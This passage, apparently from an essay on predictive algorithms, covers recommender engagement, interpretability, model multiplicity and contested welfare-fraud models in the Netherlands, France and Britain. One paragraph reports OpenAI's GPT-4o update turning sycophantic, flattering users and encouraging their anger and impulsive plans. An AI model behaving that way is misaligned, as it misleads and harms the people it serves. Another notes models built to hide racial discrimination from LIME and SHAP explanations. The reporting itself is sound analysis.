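
| Rating | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
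| Reader's feelings about their political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader's happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall but liked its political tweets less than the recent ones. Twitter had found in experiments that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so, at least for political content, higher engagement did not match users' stated preferences. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and the audit measured reactions to individual tweets rather than lasting effects.

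The team also built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the team broke ties between equally rated tweets in favour of the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply without the same loss of opponents' tweets. The team chose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might do better.

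### Experiments that rerank the feed

Researchers can change a feed without the platform's help by asking volunteers to install a browser extension that reorders posts. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, did this with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 American election campaign. A language model identified posts that expressed partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes. After a week with fewer of these posts, people felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale than a control group did. After a week with more of them, people felt 2.5 degrees colder. Both estimates are imprecise, and the first could be as low as 0.15 degrees. Neither change had a significant effect on time spent, reposts or likes.

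A larger trial found effects in the same direction. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) assigned 9,386 users of Facebook, Reddit and X to their normal feeds or to one of five alternatives for up to six months. Some alternatives promoted constructive posts, and one added news from reliable sources. On average, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's feelings about the two parties by 1.5 degrees. They reduced daily use of Facebook by 0.37 minutes and of Reddit by 0.2 minutes, but increased use of X by 0.32 minutes. At least on X, then, a feed could be less divisive without reducing engagement.

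However, users reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, and the trial found no effect on their well-being, knowledge of the news or support for political violence. The extension worked only on desktop computers, not on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, and it could not change what other people posted.

Removing unpleasant content can even do harm. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-week experiment with 664 people that hid toxic posts and comments from randomly chosen users. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 SD, and the share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding a similar number of posts at random had no such effect, so seeing fewer posts does not alone explain the result. Users also became lonelier, perhaps because many of the hidden posts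 came from people they knew or concerned disputes they cared about. The result needs repeating in a larger sample, but it suggests that rude content is not necessarily bad for the people who read it. The experiment did not measure the harm that toxic posts do to the people they attack.

### A campaign that taught the recommender

A recommender may also learn from a platform's attempt to reduce engagement. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that wanted people to spend less time on it late at night. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it promoted videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. Users randomly assigned to the campaign used the platform 14.75 per cent more late at night and 2.18 per cent more overall, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign.

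Luo and colleagues attribute this to new data from the campaign. The recommender had underestimated how much some users liked videos of celebrities, and because it seldom showed them any, it had little data to correct the estimate. With the campaign's data, it showed these users more celebrity videos, even after the sleep reminders had stopped.

The recommender had improved by the usual measure, since it now matched videos to users' interests more closely. But the platform had set out to help people sleep, and the recommender had no target that represented sleep. It could treat any response to the reminders, including watching them to the end, as evidence of interest.

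### Jobs people want and jobs they can get

Designers of job recommenders face a similar choice of target. Their systems can suggest the jobs a person would like most or the jobs the person is most likely to get. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches, working with the French public employment service. The service emailed 102,314 jobseekers in March 2022, of whom 18,947 took part, and 150,000 in June 2023, of whom 30,973 took part.

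One existing algorithm matched vacancies to the occupation, wage, location and other criteria jobseekers had given. Another learned from past hires to predict who would get which job. The two rarely agreed, and on average the vacancy ranked first by predicted hiring ranked 2,027th by stated criteria. The typical vacancy recommended by stated criteria offered a 2 per cent chance of success, against 6 per cent for one recommended by predicted hiring.

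The team's model of job search combines the two considerations. Let a be the chance that a person who sees a vacancy applies for it, and p the chance that an application succeeds. Under the model's assumptions, the value of showing someone a vacancy is proportional to

p × [−ln(1 − a)].

The term in brackets rises with how much the person would gain from the job. The table gives three invented vacancies.

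| Vacancy | Chance of applying | Chance an application succeeds | Value × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream job | 30% | 2% | 7.1 |
| Good job | 15% | 6% | 9.8 |
| Unappealing job | 2% | 10% | 2.0 |

A job recommender would rank a dream job first if it predicted which jobs a user will apply for, and an unappealing job first if it predicted which applications will succeed. Neither prediction would put a good job first, although that is the most valuable one to recommend.

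In the first experiment, jobseekers responded better to mixtures of the two rankings than to either alone. The second experiment tested new algorithms. The most successful, Vadore.2, predicts hires but also accounts for jobseekers' preferences and how likely they are to apply. It far outperformed the two original algorithms and came close to the best ranking possible under the model. An algorithm that predicted only applications did slightly worse than Vadore.2.

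Everyone in the experiments received recommendations, so the results do not establish how much any design helped compared with no recommendations. The measure of benefit also comes from the model rather than from how people fared in their new jobs. The model does not account for competition, although a vacancy recommended to thousands of people becomes harder for each of them to get.

### Does engagement track value?

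Defenders of engagement metrics can point to the French result, where ranking by what people did (apply for jobs) came close to ranking by what was good for them. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than bestseller lists did, though some gained much more than others. Even in the Twitter audit, users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall.

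Engagement is probably a better measure of what users value when the action takes effort or carries some risk. People tend to think before applying for a job, which takes time and may end in rejection, but they can linger on an insult without thinking. A platform could therefore give more weight to deliberate actions, though even these may not express a simple preference. In a survey of 100 users by Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, 32 had interacted with content, or avoided doing so, to influence what other people saw.

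Recommenders can also suggest the opposite of what a user is interested in. Solheim and Wang (2026) report in *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media* that social media algorithms suggested more weight-loss content to users who had shown an interest in body positivity, a movement that encourages people to accept their bodies as they are.

### Asking people instead

Stated preferences also have faults. People may give answers that make them look good, and nobody can rate every post they see. In Anwar and colleagues' model, temptation influences ratings too, but less strongly than it influences choices.

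Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with posts from unreliable sources. When asked to build a feed for an imaginary person, participants produced one that had more reliable sources than a feed designed to maximise engagement, and they found it more satisfying. They balanced accuracy and diversity against entertainment and relevance. The study excluded people whose behaviour matched their stated preferences, so it cannot show how common the mismatch is. Choosing posts for someone else is also easier than reading them oneself when tired.

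People's immediate approval can mislead developers as badly as clicks can. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and encouraging their anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably weakened the signal that limited sycophancy. Most of its tests had gone well, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The update included other changes, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. Although a thumbs-up is a stated preference, people give it just after reading an answer,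 before they know whether the advice was good.

### Who decides what is good for users

A platform that overrides what people click on may be imposing its own idea of what they should want. Hiding toxic posts caused harm even though the researchers had expected that it might well help, which strengthens this objection. Reranking to reduce political hostility raises another worry, because a company that can make people feel warmer towards a party can also make them feel colder.

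But a platform that ranks by clicks also makes a decision for its users, because it counts their impulsive choices for more than their considered ones. The objection is much weaker when users set the goal themselves, for instance by choosing between feeds. In an experiment in *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms* (Schleef, 2026), people made choices of higher expected value when the algorithm served only their interests, so users may gain from choosing well. However, offering a choice may not be enough. X let its users switch to a chronological feed in 2023, but 76 per cent of the participants in one study were using the algorithmic feed, the default. They may have preferred it or may just never have changed the setting.

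### Do recommenders change what people want?

If recommenders change people's preferences, engagement becomes an even less reliable target, because a platform could raise it by making people easier to please or to provoke. This would be a form of performativity.

The best evidence comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), an experiment that randomly assigned 4,965 American users to X's default algorithmic feed or its chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became more engaged and moved towards conservative positions on several issues. For example, 25 per cent considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who did not switch, and 12 per cent followed conservative accounts,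 compared with 8 per cent. The algorithm did not measurably change which party people supported, how hostile they were to the other party or how satisfied they were with life.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because people keep following the accounts the algorithm introduced them to. The same habit could also help explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effects from replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Most people in such studies have used the algorithm for years, so any lasting change may already have happened.

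Other evidence is weaker. Researchers once suspected YouTube of gradually leading viewers to extreme videos, but Milli and colleagues cite later studies in which viewers often found such videos through subscriptions and links from other sites. In the sleep campaign, the recommender probably discovered an existing taste for celebrity videos rather than creating one. The experiments provide evidence of modest changes in attitudes and in the accounts people follow, on one platform and over a few weeks. They do not show that recommenders reshape people's tastes to make them more profitable, although few experiments last long enough to detect that.

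Even a modest effect makes users' real preferences harder to measure. Researchers often use a chronological feed to represent what users chose for themselves, but some users follow accounts they would never have found without the algorithm.

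## Opacity and arbitrary decisions

In March 2023 Twitter published much of the code that ranks tweets for its users, but most users still could not find out why they had been shown a particular tweet. Few of them can read code, and Twitter did not release the trained model or its data. The model is a neural network with about 48 million adjustable weights, too many for anyone to follow. This is relevant to the fifth premise of the argument against relying on accuracy, because it is hard to object to a decision without knowing how it was made.

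Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in 2016: secrecy, lack of expertise, and complexity. A company can end secrecy by publishing its model, and people who lack expertise can consult an expert. Neither remedy works if the model is too complex for even its developers to follow. COMPAS is secret but probably not complex. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) notes that, judging by COMPAS's documentation, people could follow the model if its maker published it.

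### Secret scores in court

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him a high risk on all three of its scales. The judge refused probation, citing the score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision, and sentenced him to six years of confinement and five of supervision. Loomis appealed, partly because he could not check the score's accuracy, since COMPAS's maker treats the weighting of its factors as a trade secret.

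In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he had seen his COMPAS score and a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 arrests, and could have disputed any of them. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports that all seven justices agreed on the result and that the developer of COMPAS had not designed it for sentencing.

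The court also barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision. Any report containing a score must include a warning to the judge that the weights are secret, that nobody has validated the tool for Wisconsin's population, that some studies suggest it may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk, and that such tools need constant monitoring. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

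Rudin writes that COMPAS needs more than 130 factors. If staff mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), and a defendant who checks the answers can't tell which errors matter without knowing the weights. Secrecy hampers judges too. By Rudin's account, the COMPAS score excludes the seriousness of the current crime, so a judge who assumes that it is included will give it too little weight. The rule that the score may not be the deciding factor is also hard to enforce, because any judge can say, as Loomis's did, that the sentence would have been the same without the score.

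Teachers in Houston had more success. From 2011 to 2015 their school district rated them partly by EVAAS, a system from the software company SAS that compares the progress of a teacher's pupils in standardised tests with the state average. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective, and a quarter of the teachers with that rating left in 2013–14. Education Week (2017) reported that the district itself could not see how SAS calculated the scores.

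Nine teachers and their union sued the district. Their expert could not reproduce the scores, despite having far more access to the code than any teacher. The district did not check the scores, and would not promptly correct one it knew was wrong. Correcting it meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change every other teacher's score. Even a small error could change a teacher's rating, because an index of −2.01 received a lower rating than one of −1.99.

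In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that teachers had "no meaningful way to ensure correct calculation" of their value-added scores, and let their claim of unfair procedure proceed. It relied on an earlier case in which two air traffic controllers lost their jobs over drug tests that nobody could repeat because the samples no longer existed. The court rejected the teachers' other claims, including that the scores had no rational connection with good teaching, because the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools". The parties then settled, and according to the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores that they cannot independently test or challenge.

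The courts in the Loomis and Houston cases both considered how far people could check their scores and how much the scores had affected the decisions. The judge who sentenced Loomis had other grounds for the sentence, whereas Houston had made low scores an official ground for dismissing teachers. Neither court made a company reveal its formula. The Houston court thought that a public agency should instead give up a policy that depends on a secret formula.

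### Whether simple models are accurate enough

Rudin argues that courts, hospitals and lenders rarely need a *black box*, a model that people cannot follow because it is secret or too complex. The argument mainly concerns *tabular data*, the kind that fits in a spreadsheet with a meaningful fact in each column. Rudin's best-known example is a model that predicts arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20;
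- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences;
- anyone with more than three previous offences.

It predicts no arrest for everyone else. On the Broward County data, these three rules had about the same error rates as COMPAS.

A program called CORELS found the rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules,

where λ is the accuracy the developer will give up to have one rule fewer. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if it reduces errors by at least one percentage point.

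Rudin adds that simplicity can improve accuracy, because people who understand a model can find faults in its data. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, but the team improved accuracy significantly by interpreting the results and correcting the data.

Other evidence points the same way. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites the statistician David Hand's finding that simple models often achieve over 90 per cent of the predictive power of complex ones. Developers also have more flexible interpretable models than they once did. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) describes generalised additive models (GAMs), which give each feature its own curve and add up the results:

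f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ).

A lender can plot each curve and see, for example, that the first five years in a job raise the score and later years do not. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2025) compared such models in *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off*. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) regard that comparison as strong evidence that interpretability need not reduce accuracy.

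But on some problems simple models do much worse than black boxes. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models by F1 score, which counts both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect model. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.70 and XGBoost, a black box made of many decision trees, scored 0.72. On another, logistic regression scored 0.48 and XGBoost 0.94. A new interpretable neural network closed most of that gap, scoring 0.88.

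The most accurate systems are also hard to understand. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 types of model on 51 datasets. Combinations of different models did best overall, and *foundation models*, which developers train in advance on many other tables, excelled on small datasets. The tests left out distribution shift, where new data differ from the training data, so they do not show how much of this advantage would remain in another hospital or during a recession.

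Only some problems involve a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, so developers have to check for it each time. Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for yes-or-no predictions, so a developer may need to try several. Even a small loss of accuracy can matter. An interpretable model that is half a percentage point less accurate makes 5,000 more mistakes in every million decisions.

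Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how well interpretable methods perform. The weaker rule suits the mixed evidence better, because regulators could see the difference in performance and judge whether it justifies the opacity. Vendors have reason to resist both rules, since few courts would pay for a published model that is three lines long. Some defend secrecy because it protects models against gaming. Rudin answers that people can game a model only if it is badly designed. This is too strong, because some features that are easy to manipulate, such as a cough, also predict well.

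### Explanations that do not match the model

Many institutions, especially lenders, keep using black-box models and explain their results afterwards. *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring* (2025) notes that the law requires lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. Two common tools are LIME, which fits a simple model to the black box's behaviour on cases close to one person's, and SHAP, which divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) warns that both can misrepresent how the model works. Rudin argues that some mismatch is inevitable, since a simple explanation that always agreed with the black box could replace it. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one person in ten.

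An explanation can predict a model's results well and still be wrong about their cause. Suppose a bank uses a secret model that refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants, all because of a recent default. Of the 100 refused, 95 live in the north of the city, as do 50 of the 900 accepted. The explanation "the bank refuses people from the north" fits 945 of the 1,000 decisions, although the model doesn't use addresses. A refused applicant who believed this explanation might move house, which wouldn't change the model's decision.

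Rudin thinks ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a formula to the scores, found that race helped to predict them even after allowing for age and criminal history, and inferred that COMPAS depended on race. A model that ignored race but used age in a more complicated way could have produced the same pattern. This objection does not apply to the gap in error rates, which ProPublica measured directly.

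Developers can also exploit the mismatch between a model's explanations and how it actually makes decisions. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated by race, but the explanations generated by LIME and SHAP made them look harmless. Counterfactual explanations, which describe changes to the facts that would have led to a different result, are harder to fake because anyone with access to the model can test those changes. However, each explanation gives only one set of changes that would alter the result.

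Rough explanations can still help find gross faults. Rudin mentions a neural network that relied on the word "portable" in X-ray images, which described the equipment and not the patient. She accepts that an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed this.

### Interpretable models that still fail

People can fully understand a model and still find it unfit for its purpose. The CORELS rules predict arrest, so they have all the faults of that target. A 19-year-old man with no criminal record can see exactly why the rules flag him, but he can only wait until he turns 21. Amsterdam chose an interpretable design for Smart Check and still had to shelve it.

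*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2020) warns that a model may show no effect of race because it has attributed that effect to postcodes. A model may also ignore a feature that matters only to people with a rare disease, and so predict poorly for them while remaining accurate overall. Interpretable models are not always easier to explain. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a study of public policy decisions in which they had no inherent advantage. Interpretability helps most when someone who knows the subject examines the model and can act on what they find, as happened with the asthma rule in Pittsburgh.

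### Equally accurate models that disagree

Suppose a bank trains two models, and each classifies 900 of the same 1,000 applicants correctly. The models disagree about an applicant whenever one is right and the other is wrong, so the number of disagreements depends on how many errors they share.

| Applicants both models get wrong | Applicants they disagree about |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0 |
| 50 | 100 |
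| 10 | 180 |
| 0 | 200 |

*Model multiplicity* is the existence of many equally accurate models that disagree about individuals. Two such models may differ only in their *random seed*, a number that determines chance elements of training, such as the starting weights of a neural network. Whether an applicant gets a loan could then depend on whether a developer set the seed to 1 or 2.

In 2020, Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun used ProPublica's data on defendants to measure how often similarly accurate models give different predictions. One model was only 1 per cent less accurate than the best but gave a different prediction for over 17 per cent of defendants. For 44 per cent, the prediction depended on which of the nearly best models a court used.

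A bank can tell a refused applicant why it uses a model that is right nine times in ten. But if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan, the bank has no reason specific to that applicant to prefer the one that refused. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* points out that equally accurate interpretable models called generalised additive models (GAMs) can also show quite different patterns, so using one would not settle which reason the bank should give.

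*When is automated decision making legitimate?* draws on a distinction by the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman between two kinds of arbitrary decision: those that apply rules inconsistently and those that lack a good reason. A fixed model is consistent because it treats identical applicants identically, but its decision about a person may still lack a good reason if equally good models disagree about that person.

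Chance can be fair, and schools sometimes allocate places by lottery. Everyone in a lottery has a known chance, and a loser may win the next one, whereas a model refuses the same applicant every time. A bank could instead average the results of many lending models trained with different random seeds, although this would make its system more complex. It could also ask a loan officer to decide the cases on which the models disagree.

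Multiplicity can also help reduce discrimination. Suppose each of the bank's two models wrongly refuses 50 people and wrongly approves 50. If the first wrongly refuses 40 women and 10 men, and the second 25 of each, the bank can choose the second without losing accuracy. In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black and colleagues argue that such alternatives usually exist, and that the law should require companies to search for them because applicants cannot. Companies could search in the same way for models that give applicants more recourse, since recourse also varies between equally accurate models.

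A developer who compares hundreds of models will find some that look fair by chance. The chosen model therefore needs a final check on new data, because an improvement seen in testing can disappear when the model is used, as happened in Amsterdam.

### One model at many institutions

The law generally requires better reasons from governments than from companies, partly because a person refused by one company can try another. That option helps little if every company uses the same model. Suppose five banks each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of reliable borrowers. If their errors are independent, all five will refuse only one reliable borrower in 100,000 (0.1⁵), but if they share a model, all five will refuse one in ten. Each bank's accuracy is the same in both cases, so no bank would notice the difference in its own figures.

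Creel and Hellman regard exclusion from a whole field of work as the main harm of arbitrary algorithms in the private sector. This can happen when every company uses the same rule, whereas an odd rule at a single company is a nuisance. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan proved in 2021 that a shared algorithm can also lower the overall quality of hiring among competing employers, even if it is more accurate than any employer's own judgment.

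In practice, different models' errors are neither fully independent nor identical. Connor Toups, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2023) examined commercial systems for classifying text, images and speech, and found that all the available systems failed on the same people's data more often than independent errors would explain. Some cases are simply hard, and the study did not cover loan or hiring decisions, so the size of the problem there is uncertain. Lenders that build separate models may also make the same mistakes if they buy the same credit files. Where equally accurate models disagree, however, institutions could use different ones without losing accuracy, and give a rejected applicant a real second chance.

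### Whether human reasons are any clearer

Defenders of predictive models reply that human decisions are opaque too, since a judge cannot say exactly how much each fact counted in deciding a sentence. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin made a similar point in favour of risk tools, observing that many criminal justice decisions had rested on a judge's intuition or an officer's habits.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* argues that models in lending, welfare and admissions mostly replace bureaucracies, which require officials to follow rules, give reasons and hear objections rather than rely on their own intuition. The legal scholar Katherine Strandburg explains that bureaucracies impose these requirements "precisely because human decision makers are inscrutable and prone to bias and error". On this account, the opacity of human minds is a reason to make institutions explain their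 decisions, whether they use people or models.

An official's stated reason can protect people even if it is a rationalisation, no more faithful than an explanation from LIME. If a loan officer writes that the bank refused an applicant because of a recent default, the applicant can prove that there was no default, and a manager can reverse the decision. The explanation about living in the north offers no such protection, because the model would refuse the same applicant at any address. A bank could fix this by promising to reconsider whenever its stated reason proves false.

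The defenders' reply is stronger where officials also give no real reasons. Bond hearings as brief as Cook County's give a defendant's lawyer little to dispute. Unlike a secret score, three published rules would give the lawyer more.

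## Contesting decisions and holding someone accountable

A lawyer with grounds to dispute a decision also needs somebody who is obliged to respond. Houston's school district knew one of its teacher scores was wrong and still would not promptly correct it. *Accountability* means that a named party has to explain a decision, correct it if it is wrong, and bear consequences for the harm. These duties easily go unmet when an institution buys a predictive model, because the vendor can say it only supplies a score, and the institution can say it doesn't know how the vendor calculated it.

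### Changing a past decision

*Contestation* means challenging a past decision to have it corrected, whereas recourse means getting a better decision next time. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, add that the two put people in different positions. An applicant who seeks recourse accepts the bank's refusal and wants its advice, while one who contests the refusal suspects a mistake that the bank may not want anyone to find.

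Counterfactual explanations are less useful for contesting a decision than for recourse. Someone planning a new application needs to know about features they can change, such as income, while someone contesting a refusal often needs to know about features that should not have counted, such as race. Huang and Grote discuss Kyle Behm, an American with bipolar disorder whose lawsuit objected to the use of personality tests in hiring for low-skilled jobs. It would have helped Behm to learn that a better test result would have got him an interview, but not that a doctorate would have done so too.

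A company that chooses which explanation to give for a decision can pick a harmless one, and giving all of them is impractical. A model might reject a Black woman, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept a white man with the same record. Only a test that changes both her race and her sex would reveal this. With three suspect features, each with one alternative, there are seven combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023.

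People can find some errors more easily by checking the data held about them than by reading an explanation of the model. If a bank refuses a mortgage because it recorded the applicant's debts wrongly, a copy of the record would reveal the mistake, but a statement of how much more income the applicant needed would not. Other errors take expertise to recognise. Huang and Grote imagine a model that predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan because vegan diets are often low in iron. This patient has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to cause a build-up of iron, so the usual link between a vegan diet and low iron doesn't apply. To object, the patient has to know that the model relied on their diet and understand how thalassaemia affects iron levels.

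Huang and Grote propose letting people test their suspicions on the model a limited number of times, with help from case workers who know what to ask. The limit is needed because unlimited queries could let someone reconstruct the model or extract private data. They also distinguish the evidence needed to start a review from the evidence needed to overturn a decision. To start a review, a person should only have to show a serious possibility of error. This standard is sensible because the institution usually holds the records that would show whether the decision was wrong. The proposal covers only fully automated decisions, and Huang and Grote leave open how much the help should cost.

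### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The official investigations of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal describe a risk model, a harsh repayment rule and officials who treated parents as fraudsters, and each did a different kind of harm. Popular accounts, by contrast, often blame an algorithm for ruining tens of thousands of families.

The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance, and parents later had to prove what they had spent. From 2013 the authority used a model trained on past applications to select new ones for staff to check. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and judged this discriminatory. It fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data.

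The tax authority's reading of the law, not the model, determined how much parents owed. If parents could not prove that they had paid their full share of the childcare costs, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Suppose a family's childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000, and the parents had receipts for €11,500. Under a proportionate rule, they would repay about €400, but the authority would demand €10,000. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, upheld this reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount. The court later acknowledged that it should have changed its position sooner.

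Officials' own decisions added to the harm. In the case that first drew attention to the scandal, they suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped the benefits of families who used it, without first establishing wrongdoing by each family. In 2017, the National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 of these families. Officials had singled them out because of the agency they used, not because of a risk score. The tax authority also labelled some parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, and then denied them an affordable repayment plan.

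A parliamentary committee concluded in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and it criticised ministers, legislators and judges as well as the tax authority. The government resigned the next month. Lighthouse Reports says it is unclear how large a role the model played. The model probably influenced which parents staff checked, and so which parents faced the repayment rule. But even a perfectly fair model would have left that rule in place, and a family that owed €400 could have coped with an unfair check.

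Parents could appeal throughout, but for years the judges accepted the rule, so an appeal could not help a parent whose only complaint was that the debt was disproportionate. Contesting a decision can correct a mistake in applying a policy much more easily than it can correct the policy itself.

### Harm that nobody measured

Rotterdam built a welfare fraud model with the consultancy Accenture and used it from 2017 to 2021. The model ranked about 30,000 welfare recipients by 315 facts about them, including caseworkers' comments on their appearance, and the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked people a year. The model's code included a script to test whether it flagged too many people of a particular sex, age, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that it had not used the script. The city said that similar internal tests later found bias,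 and that it changed the model's variables four times before suspending it.

Lighthouse Reports did some of the missing tests. It made two copies of the city's data, marked everybody as having poor Dutch in one and good Dutch in the other, and ran the model on both. People were 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group when their Dutch was marked as poor. When Lighthouse changed several features together, a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man to be flagged. Age had the most influence on the scores, and young people scored highest. But the training data contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample would have had about 880.

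These tests could not show how many people the model had wrongly flagged, because Rotterdam withheld the results of its past investigations. The city's evaluation found that the model was 50 per cent better than random selection at predicting fraud. Random checks found a breach of the rules, deliberate or not, in about 21 per cent of cases. A rate 50 per cent higher would be about 32 per cent, so about two in three investigations prompted by the model would find nothing. The people wrongly flagged had little chance to object to their selection. External auditors found that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to an article published by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

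France's family benefits agency, CNAF, does the same thing on a much larger scale. It scores more than 13 million households, and by 2023 it had not audited any of its models for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* gives the results of more than 700,000 investigations that the model had prompted since 2019. The household had to repay money in 35 per cent of them, and CNAF owed the household money in 17 per cent. At least 48 per cent therefore found no debt on either side. The model beat random selection, which had found a debt to CNAF in about 15 per cent of cases a few years earlier.

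CNAF recorded repayments, so it could report that it recovered an average of €821 per investigation. It had no comparable figure for the harm to the people investigated, whose homes inspectors could visit unannounced and whose neighbours they could question. In Lighthouse Reports' *France's Digital Inquisition*, a single mother called Juliette describes an investigator coming to her door a few months after her father died. Her family had given her money to visit him while he was ill. The investigator decided that she owed thousands of euros. Juliette did not know that an algorithm was flagging people like her.

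CNAF has defended its variables as statistically justified and used without discriminatory intent. That does not answer the complaint, since a model can discriminate without intent. Some of the model's rules also looked arbitrary. In the version used until 2020, a recipient's score rose if they had last emailed CNAF three or four months earlier, and fell again at five months.

Fifteen organisations challenged CNAF's scoring algorithm before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, in October 2024, and ten more joined them in January 2026. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), by La Quadrature du Net, one of the claimants, reports that France's rights ombudsman supported the discrimination claim in an opinion to the court. The claimants also obtained a 2025 CNAF study that they say acknowledged discriminatory effects. La Quadrature du Net (2026) told the court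 that the study covered both the old model and the one that replaced it in January 2026. CNAF had earlier refused to release the code of a model still in use, but after years of requests and a lawsuit it published the new model's code in January 2026.

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing AI to choose which claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, its staff should review. It promises that staff will make every decision, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November. A few weeks earlier, the member of parliament Ben Spencer had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of these referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between protected groups. The government replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department does not use AI "to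 refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and gave no rates. Both statements can be true, because a review of whether a claim is correct is not a fraud investigation. But a claimant whom a model wrongly selects for review still has to produce the documents, and the reply does not cover how often that happens or to whom.

### What appeals cost

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues argue that predictive optimization creates a dilemma over appeals. Institutions adopt it largely to save money, but a meaningful appeal needs staff who can examine a case and give reasons, and paying them uses up the savings. An institution that keeps the savings therefore leaves people with no effective way to object.

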